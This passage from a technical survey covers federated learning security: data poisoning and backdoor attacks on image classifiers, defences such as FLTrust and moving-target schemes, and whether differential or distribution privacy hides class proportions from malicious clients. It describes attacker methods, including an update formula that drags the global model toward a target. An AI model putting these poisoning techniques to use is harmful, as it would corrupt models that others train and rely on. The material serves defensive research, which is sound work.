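| 80% | 5.4 | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 9.0 | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust still worked fairly well at a distance of 1.0, whereas Zawad and colleagues' backdoor attackers lost more than half their success on CIFAR-10 at 0.5. The two experiments measure different things under different conditions, but together they suggest that a defender can manage with a rougher idea of the global distribution than a backdoor attacker needs. That would favour withholding the exact proportions from clients while the server collects a roughly representative sample. The sample can't be too skewed, though, because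 with strongly skewed server data the CIFAR-10 model was useless even without an attack.

The backdoor's success rate stayed at or below 4% on both datasets, however skewed the server's data were. At the most extreme skew, this is weak evidence of protection because the model was wrong most of the time anyway. The result is more informative when 60% of the server's data came from one class, because the CIFAR-10 model was still 79% accurate without an attack.

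Cao and colleagues also proved that FLTrust's final model stays within a bounded distance of the best possible one, for any number of malicious clients. The bound shrinks as the server's dataset grows. The proof assumes that the error is strongly convex and that the server's and every honest client's examples come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover neural networks or heterogeneous clients, the cases where the choice of server data matters most.

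### References other than a server dataset

To get clean examples for the server, Cao and colleagues suggest hiring people to label some or asking employees to produce them, as Google did for its keyboard. They acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons these examples. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) likewise assumes the server has a small clean test set. *FedGuard* (2025) argues that current defences remain limited when many clients are malicious, several attacks occur at once and clients' data differ greatly.

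The server can also make its own reference data. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server generates a synthetic dataset from the sequence of global models and needs no examples that resemble the clients' data. But malicious clients who frequently take part in training receive much the same sequence. If that sequence contains enough information to build a useful reference dataset, it may also contain enough for an attacker to imitate the global data, as the attackers who reconstructed training images did.

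Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, replace the reference dataset with a few clients that the server knows to be honest. The server reduces all the updates to the two dimensions in which they vary most and groups nearby ones, using the distance between two of the trusted clients to decide what counts as near. It then generates artificial points at the edge of the honest group, so that honest clients with unusual data can join it. The method needs at least two trusted clients but no information about the global class mix. However, Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers don't know how the server combines the updates, so the method relies on a different secret.

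A defence can also base trust on the first rounds of training, which Sameera K. M. and colleagues assume are free of attackers. They record how similar honest updates are to one another in these rounds, fit a normal distribution to the similarities, and later exclude updates that don't match it. They report that this raised accuracy on the class under attack by 43 to 65%. Their threat model covers attackers who relabel one class as another, but not those who plant a trigger. The method doesn't require the server to hold data or keep the distribution secret, but its main assumption fails if an attacker is present from the start.

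### Moving targets and decoys

Two broader families of security measures resemble hiding or falsifying the distribution. Moving-target defences keep changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date, and deception defences plant false information or decoys. Recent examples change who takes part, how updates are combined or what an intruder finds on a machine, but none of those described here falsifies the class proportions.

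*Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized FL with Non-IID Data* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) studied federations without a central server, in which each client exchanges models with its neighbours. Clients scored their neighbours' models by similarity to their own and by error on their own data, and dropped neighbours with poor scores. They could also switch at random between aggregation rules. When seven of the ten clients were malicious and used false labels, the standard rules scored below 0.2 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Changing neighbours kept the score above 0.9 on MNIST and 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

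Switching only the aggregation rule did no better than the fixed rules against false labels. This is weak evidence against unpredictability as a defence, because the attackers used simple methods and weren't trying to exploit a particular rule. Backdoors were harder to stop. Under every defence, they succeeded more often as the number of malicious clients grew, although changing both neighbours and rules gave the lowest success rate in two of the three network layouts. Feng and colleagues' scores clearly separated honest clients from those that added noise to their models, but not from those that planted backdoors.

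Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack*, instead change which devices take part. A neural network analyses each device's network traffic for signs that an attacker is taking control and predicts which devices will send poisoned updates. The server excludes devices flagged with high confidence and chooses among the rest by weighing accuracy against delay. In simulations with ten devices in moving vehicles, they report that the method excluded malicious models acceptably and improved accuracy. As a side effect, excluding devices also changes the mix of classes in each round's training data.

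They also describe an earlier defence that tries to fool attackers by using several models to train the main one. They point out that this fails against an attacker who fully controls training on the compromised devices, which is the usual assumption in research on poisoned updates. *FedStrategist* (2025) gives one reason to adapt the aggregation rule during training, which is that fixed defences are predictable.

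Deception defences in federated systems have so far tended to mislead attackers about machines. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Temporal Graph Learning with Digital Twin–Guided Adaptive Deception* (2026) describes a system for medical devices that redirects suspicious traffic to a honeypot, a decoy that records what an intruder does. The decoy doesn't misrepresent the training data, and legitimate users have no reason to visit it. A false class distribution lacks this advantage because honest clients would receive it too.

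Decoys also fail when attackers recognise them. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which trains an automated defender to place decoys in a network, cites work by Vetterl and Clayton showing that attackers can identify simpler honeypots by small differences in how they implement network protocols. In federated learning, attackers could use the global model to detect a false distribution.

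## Noise, secure aggregation and formal distribution privacy

A server that withholds or falsifies the class proportions must still send clients the global model, and a malicious client can estimate the proportions from it. Better protection would have to change what clients can infer from the model. Secure aggregation, differential privacy and distribution privacy all limit what someone can learn from a computation, but a technique that hides information from the server may hide nothing from a client that receives every global model.

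### Secure aggregation

In the earlier federation of cats, dogs and birds, clients A, B and C contribute 2.1, 0 and −0.1 to the change in the first weight, after weighting by their numbers of examples. If they add masks of +5, −2 and −3, the server receives 7.1, −2.0 and −3.1, which reveal little about any one client (real protocols use random masks that hide the values completely). But the masks sum to zero, so the server still gets the correct total of 2.0 and sends every client a model that includes this change. A malicious client uses the total to work out that 60% of the examples are cats. Apart from rounding, secure aggregation does not affect the accuracy of the client's estimate.

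Wang and colleagues claim that their attacks, which count the clients holding a class, also work under differential privacy because the attacks don't need individual updates. But differential privacy adds noise that stays in the total, so the effect of that noise on the attacks has to be measured.

Secure aggregation does protect against a curious server. *Whispers of Data* and *Fed-Listing* both need a single client's updates, which the server would no longer see. But secure aggregation does not prevent inference from the combined model. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up updates without decrypting them, does not prevent this either, as Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*.

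### Why differential privacy leaves the proportions exposed

Differential privacy adds noise to the global model, but its guarantee covers only small changes in the data. Suppose a federation holds 10,000 records and trains with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, where the guarantee is for replacing one record. Reducing the share of cats from 60% to 50% means replacing 1,000 records. Each replacement can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $e$, so 1,000 of them can multiply it by up to $e^{1000}$, which is too large a bound to guarantee anything.

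A simpler release shows how easily an attacker could learn the proportions, although an empty guarantee doesn't by itself prove that they can. If the federation published its number of cats with enough Laplace noise for $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise would have a standard deviation of 1.4 cats. The published share would typically be wrong by about a hundredth of a percentage point, and the release would still satisfy differential privacy. A group bound of 1 for 1,000 records would require $\varepsilon = 0.001$ per record. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 1,400 cats, or 14 percentage points, which would obscure a difference of ten points but make the count nearly useless.

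Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021) point out in *Attribute Privacy* that differential privacy was designed to let analysts learn about a population without exposing individuals. Its guarantees for groups are meaningful only when the group is small compared with the dataset.

Protecting whole clients instead of records helps only in special cases. With 20 hospitals of equal size, replacing all the data at two of them could move a class share by ten percentage points. A client-level $\varepsilon$ of 1 would then give a group bound of 2, a meaningful limit under which no outcome could become more than about 7.4 times as likely. But if the same shift came from small changes at all 20 hospitals, the bound would be 20 and the factor about 485 million. The guarantee thus depends on how the difference is spread over the clients, which is irrelevant to an attacker interested in the total.

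### Inference from noisy updates

Liu and colleagues tested their inference of class proportions against local differential privacy, in which each client clips its update and adds noise before sending it. They set the noise by the formula

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 50,\quad \delta = 10^{-5},$$

which gives $\sigma \approx 0.097$, and took the median length of the honest updates as the clipping limit. Over 30 attempts the estimates were less accurate than without noise, but still notably closer to the true mix than the clients' own proportions were. The paper gives these results only as a plot. As the earlier comparison of guesses showed, a client's own mix is also an easy benchmark to beat.

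This noise was very weak. Even a valid guarantee with $\varepsilon = 50$ would let an outcome become $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely. The standard proof of the formula also requires $\varepsilon$ below 1. At 50, the formula adds too little noise to meet the stated guarantee. For a change as large as the clipping limit, the exact $\delta$ is about 0.6 instead of the stated 0.00001.

A rough calculation suggests why the inference survived and why stronger noise could change the result. The attacker fits the observed change with one direction for each class, so only the noise along those ten directions matters, however many weights the network has. The calculation assumes that each client's noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the clipping limit in every weight. Averaging over ten clients leaves noise of about 3% of the limit along any one direction. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it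 would be about 150% of the limit, longer than any clipped update, and the attacker would learn very little from a single round. An attacker who could average over 100 rounds would reduce the noise to about 15% of the limit. These figures are estimates from the formula, not measurements, and differences between the clients' data would add error.

*Whispers of Data* does include stronger noise, though its attacker is a server watching one client. The table shows the total absolute error in the estimated class proportions (maximum 2) and the accuracy of the target client's model.

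| $\varepsilon$ | Error in estimated proportions | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.125 | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.143 | 87.8% |
| 5 | 0.148 | 85.7% |
| 2 | 0.165 | 77.3% |
| 1 | 0.261 | 50.5% |

Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 40 to 1 roughly doubled the estimate's error, but the estimate was still fairly good, and the model lost 38 points of accuracy. The attack infers the class mix from the model's performance on each class over time, so it has some signal as long as the model is useful. The server can also add the same noise to the clients it simulates, so that its inference network is trained with that noise. A malicious client sees only an average over clients, which contains less noise than a single update but mixes many clients' training, so these error figures don't carry over to client-side attacks.

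Dropout, which disturbs training by switching off random parts of a network, has not stopped inference either. Wang and colleagues' attacks succeeded on MNIST even though both networks they used there contained dropout layers.

### What noise does to poisoning

In Liu and colleagues' test, noise did not protect the global model, although it might have done so even if it failed to hide the class proportions. Their backdoor succeeded about as often with differential privacy as without any defence. Training beforehand on data with the global class mix made little difference when the attacker struck in round 11, but it made the attack markedly more successful in rounds 16 and 21.

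Liu and colleagues added noise only to the honest updates, because an attacker who controls a client can leave it out. They explain the result by saying that noise made the honest updates less useful, so the poisoned one counted for more. A server can clip an update that is too long, but it can't easily check whether a client added the required noise. The attacker can't avoid noise that the server adds after combining the updates. Liu and colleagues did not test server-side noise, but Wang, Tong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Naseri and colleagues which found that both local and server-side noise can weaken backdoors. The effect on backdoors therefore seems to depend on the attack and on who adds the noise.

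Wang, Tong and colleagues studied attacks in which compromised clients train the model to be less accurate overall. They used three protocols for local differential privacy. In LDPSGD, clients add noise to their gradients during training. PrivateFL does the same but also gives each client a private layer that adapts its inputs. In LDP-FL, clients randomly replace each weight with one of two permitted values, so that the replacement equals the original weight on average.

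With two of 20 clients compromised and no robust aggregation, LDPSGD's error on MNIST rose from 5% to 31% when the attackers sent random updates and to 85% when they trained in reverse, even though they followed the noise rules. A more targeted version raised it to 89%. In that version the attackers train honestly on their own data to estimate what the other clients will send, then calculate the update that would move the average to the model they want:

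$$\theta_{\text{adv}} = \frac{N\,\theta_{\text{target}} - (N-n)\,\theta_{\text{est}}}{n},$$

where $N$ is the number of clients and $n$ the number of attackers. The clients in these tests had nearly identical class mixes, so the attackers' own data were a good guide to everyone else's. If the mixes differed, an estimate of the global data might improve $\theta_{\text{est}}$, but the study doesn't test this.

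Stronger privacy made the model easier to damage. At $\varepsilon = 0.75$, attackers who compromised 5 to 10% of clients could attack LDPSGD and PrivateFL highly effectively, even under robust aggregation. Some of that damage may come from the noise alone. LDP-FL trained successfully at $\varepsilon = 0.674$ and failed at 0.673, a boundary so sharp that it probably reflects details of the set-up. But noise also makes honest updates differ more, so malicious updates are harder to distinguish from them. Wang, Tong and colleagues' strongest attack on robust rules exploits this, though it assumes that the attackers can see the honest clients' noisy updates.

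When clients' data differed strongly, three compromised clients reduced accuracy under LDPSGD with a trimmed mean by only about 10%. The researchers suggest that the attackers trained on data with an uneven class mix and so produced uneven updates, which the trimmed mean was more likely to discard. If so, an attacker with data closer to the global mix might have less of its updates discarded, and noise that obscured the global mix would have some value. The experiments don't include such an attacker or test backdoors.

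### Attribute privacy and distribution privacy

A formal privacy guarantee for the class proportions must define the proportions as the secret. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings do this with two forms of attribute privacy. Dataset attribute privacy protects a fact about the collected data, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, even if everyone knows how common the disease is in the population. Distributional attribute privacy protects how common the disease is in the population.

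For the dataset version, let $X$ be the dataset, $X_i$ the column holding a sensitive attribute and $g(X_i)$ the property to hide, such as the share of cats. A secret $s_a$ is the statement that $g(X_i)$ lies in some range $a$. A mechanism $\mathcal{M}$, meaning any randomised procedure that turns the data into an output, is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private if

$$P(\mathcal{M}(X)\in S \mid s_a, \theta) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{M}(X)\in S \mid s_b, \theta) + \delta$$

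for every set $S$ of outputs, every pair of secrets that the data owner wants to make indistinguishable, and every distribution $\theta$ that might have produced the data. The condition applies only to secrets that are possible under $\theta$. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings assume that the records are independent draws from one distribution, which doesn't describe a federation whose clients differ.

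In the distributional version, the secret is a parameter of the distribution, such as whether the probability of a cat is 0.6 or 0.5. The two versions are nearly the same for large datasets, because the share of cats among 10,000 random examples is typically within half a percentage point of the population share.

Distribution privacy, which Kawamoto and Murakami introduced in 2019 for single records, is simpler to state. Chen and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, apply it to whole datasets. The data owner lists pairs of candidate distributions $(\theta_i, \theta_j)$ that an attacker should not be able to tell apart. For each pair, in both directions, the mechanism must satisfy

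$$P(\mathcal{M}(X)\in S \mid X\sim\theta_i) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{M}(X)\in S \mid X\sim\theta_j) + \delta.$$

The probabilities cover both the random drawing of the data and any noise in the mechanism, whereas differential privacy compares two fixed datasets. If $\delta$ is zero and an attacker initially thinks two candidates are equally likely, it can pick the right one at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ of the time, which is 52.5% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$. The guarantee applies only to the listed pairs, so hiding the difference between 60% and 50% cats doesn't necessarily hide the difference between 60% and 30%.

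### The Wasserstein mechanism

Chen and Ohrimenko adapted a mechanism by Song and colleagues that adds noise in proportion to how far apart the candidates' outputs can be. Let $F(X)$ be the list of numbers to publish and $f_\theta$ its distribution when the data come from $\theta$. Imagine turning $f_{\theta_i}$ into $f_{\theta_j}$ by moving probability from one output to another, in the way that keeps the longest single move as short as possible. The length of that longest move is the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$. (The ordinary Wasserstein distance used earlier to compare class mixes counts total movement instead.) If $\Delta$ is the largest such distance over all the listed pairs, then publishing

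$$F(X) + Z, \qquad Z_k \sim \mathrm{Lap}(\Delta/\varepsilon)$$

with independent noise $Z_k$ on every number satisfies distribution privacy with $\delta = 0$.

Two candidate distributions for the three-animal federation are the true mix of 60% cats, 28% dogs and 12% birds, and an alternative of 50% cats, 38% dogs and 12% birds. For each candidate, $F$ is the first change in the three output biases of an untrained model when the learning rate is 0.1 and the data match the candidate's proportions exactly.

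| | Cat bias | Dog bias | Bird bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% cats, 28% dogs | +0.027 | −0.005 | −0.021 |
| 50% cats, 38% dogs | +0.017 | +0.005 | −0.021 |
| Absolute difference | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |

Each candidate gives only one possible output, so all the probability moves the same distance, $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale 0.02 to each bias, with a standard deviation of 0.028, about as large as the biggest change in the table. Hiding a difference of ten percentage points in a single step would therefore mask most of what these three biases contribute to training.

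When the data are random, rare extreme outputs can make $W_\infty$ very large. In an example by Chen and Ohrimenko, the outputs are 1, 2, 3 and 100. The first candidate distribution gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the second 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One tenth of the probability has to move from 100 to 3, so $W_\infty$ is 97, although all the other moves have length 1. Their approximate version of the mechanism ignores a share $\delta$ of the probability. Setting $\delta = 0.1$ here cuts the noise by a factor of 97, but the protection could then fail one time in ten, so the approximate version needs less extreme data to be useful.

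Computing $W_\infty$ often takes too much computation, so Chen and Ohrimenko also propose the Expected Value Mechanism. If two candidates' outputs have the same shape and differ only by a shift, the noise can depend on the distance between their averages. One variant adds noise only along that shift. Another uses the data's natural variation, which already hides part of the difference.

### Measured protection and its cost

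Chen and Ohrimenko tested these variants on records from the 1994 US census by publishing five statistics about a sample of 100 people: average age, years of education and weekly working hours, the number who had never married and the number of women. The secret was the share of the sample earning more than $50,000 a year. They modelled the statistics as normally distributed, with the same spread for every candidate share. Under that assumption, the Laplace version of the Expected Value Mechanism is equivalent to the Wasserstein mechanism. The table gives the error of the Gaussian versions, measured as the Euclidean distance between the true and published statistics, when the two shares to hide differ by ten percentage points.

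| Noise | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy for a group of 100 | 7,395 | 1,540 | 293 |
| Expected Value Mechanism | 177 | 35 | 7.1 |
| Noise in one direction, counting natural variation | 70 | 13 | 1.2 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the error of the Expected Value Mechanism was 1/44 that of group differential privacy. But an error of 35 over five statistics is about 16 for each, so the published average age might be wrong by 16 years. Adding noise in one direction reduced the error to 13 and left other combinations of the statistics accurate. The errors at $\varepsilon = 5$ are much smaller, but the proofs for the Gaussian versions assume that $\varepsilon$ is at most 1.

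They then tried to infer whether 45% or 55% of a sample had high incomes. The attacker drew 200 samples from separate census records, half at 45% and half at 55%, and trained a simple classifier on their statistics. Without a defence, the classifier was right 75% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. The noise is inversely proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the basic mechanism's error at this setting would be about 350, even though two of the five statistics can't exceed 100. The directional version's error would be at most about 140. The mechanisms can therefore defeat this attack, but the strongest protection removes most of the information in the released statistics.

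### From five statistics to many rounds of training

Applying the mechanism to federated learning would first require a list of class mixes to make indistinguishable. It would then require the distribution of the global model's change under each mix, which depends on the current weights, the differences between clients, the server's random selection and the local training. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings warn that the original mechanism may require computing an exponential number of Wasserstein distances. A network with millions of weights would need an approximation. Chen and Ohrimenko prove how much privacy an approximation loses, but only when its error has a known limit.

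The guarantee must also cover all the models together. With ordinary differential privacy, every round adds fresh noise, so the values of $\varepsilon$ can be added up. Distribution privacy also counts the randomness of the data, which the clients reuse in every round, so its values cannot be added in the same way. Suppose two hospitals each hold a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Under one candidate distribution their values always match, and under the other they always differ. Publishing either value alone reveals nothing about which distribution is true ($\varepsilon = 0$), but publishing both reveals it.

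A sound approach would treat the whole sequence of global models as one output. In the example with three biases, if the models differed by 0.02 in each of 100 rounds, the total difference would be 2, and the Laplace noise in every round would need a scale of 2, about 75 times the largest change in the first round. Gaussian noise grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of rounds, but would still need to be ten times as large as for one round. This calculation is only an illustration. A real proof would also have to account for how the noise in one round changes the model that clients train on in the next.

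Adding noise only where the class mix affects the model looks like a cheaper option, but it has an awkward consequence. Let $d_c$ again be the change that one step on class $c$ would cause. Noise that moves the model along the differences between classes can be written as $\sum_c z_c d_c$, with random numbers $z_c$ that sum to zero, and then

$$\sum_c p(c)\,d_c + \sum_c z_c\,d_c = \sum_c \big(p(c)+z_c\big)\,d_c.$$

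The server would in effect be training on a randomly distorted class mix. If it has to distort the mix anyway, it could choose a fixed mix that doesn't depend on the data.

### Secrecy and a useful model

Hiding the class proportions conflicts with accuracy because a good classifier uses them. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction for an input $x$ is

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c)\,P(x \mid c)}{\sum_{j} p(j)\,P(x \mid j)}.$$

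If the global data contain 60% cats and 12% birds, a well-trained model should assign "cat" five times the probability of "bird" for a blurred photograph equally typical of both. Anyone who could recognise such photographs could infer the ratio of cats to birds in the data from the model's predictions. The update formula for the output biases also implies that predictions reflect class proportions, since a bias stops changing only when the model's average predicted probability for a class equals that class's share of the data.

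How much this matters depends on the task. If every photograph clearly shows its class, the model can classify each one with near certainty, and the class proportions hardly affect its predictions. In medical diagnosis, where the evidence is often ambiguous, the prevalence of a disease can determine the prediction.

Class-balanced training gives every class the same total influence, so one step changes the model by $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c d_c$ for $C$ classes. The true proportions no longer appear in this formula, which suggests that balancing would weaken the signal used by client-side inference. This conclusion comes from the formula rather than from an experiment. Sending clients the correct class weights would still reveal the proportions.

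Clients could instead balance the classes within their own data. Client A would give equal weight to its cats and dogs, B to all three animals, and C to its dogs and birds. If each client's overall weight stayed the same, the effective mix would be 40% cats, 45% dogs and 15% birds. An attacker who mistook this for the true mix of 60%, 28% and 12% would be off by a chi-squared distance of 0.18. Local balancing therefore partly hides the true mix, but birds still look rare because few examples belong to clients that have them. Clients could balance the classes fully, without being told the weights, by sending a separate summed update for each class through secure aggregation and letting the server combine the class totals equally. With ten classes, each client would send ten updates instead of one, and the server would learn the class counts.

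Balancing also leaves indirect clues to the data distribution. If the training data includes only 120 birds, the model will probably recognise new birds less reliably than cats, however heavily those birds are weighted. *Whispers of Data* exploits such differences.

The balanced model will be less accurate for users whose data follow the global mix. Suppose a blurred photograph is twice as typical of birds as of cats, but cats are five times as common in the global data. The balanced model favours a bird by two to one, although a cat is two and a half times as likely. Each client could correct this by multiplying the predicted probabilities by its own class proportions and rescaling them to add up to one. In a heterogeneous federation, this might suit clients better than using the global proportions.

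It is harder to say whether balancing would hinder a backdoor. If attackers benefit from training on the same effective mix as the other clients, balancing would make their task easier, because they would know to use equal shares without inferring anything. If they benefit from examples of the inputs on which the backdoor will be tested, they would still want the true proportions. Zawad and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.
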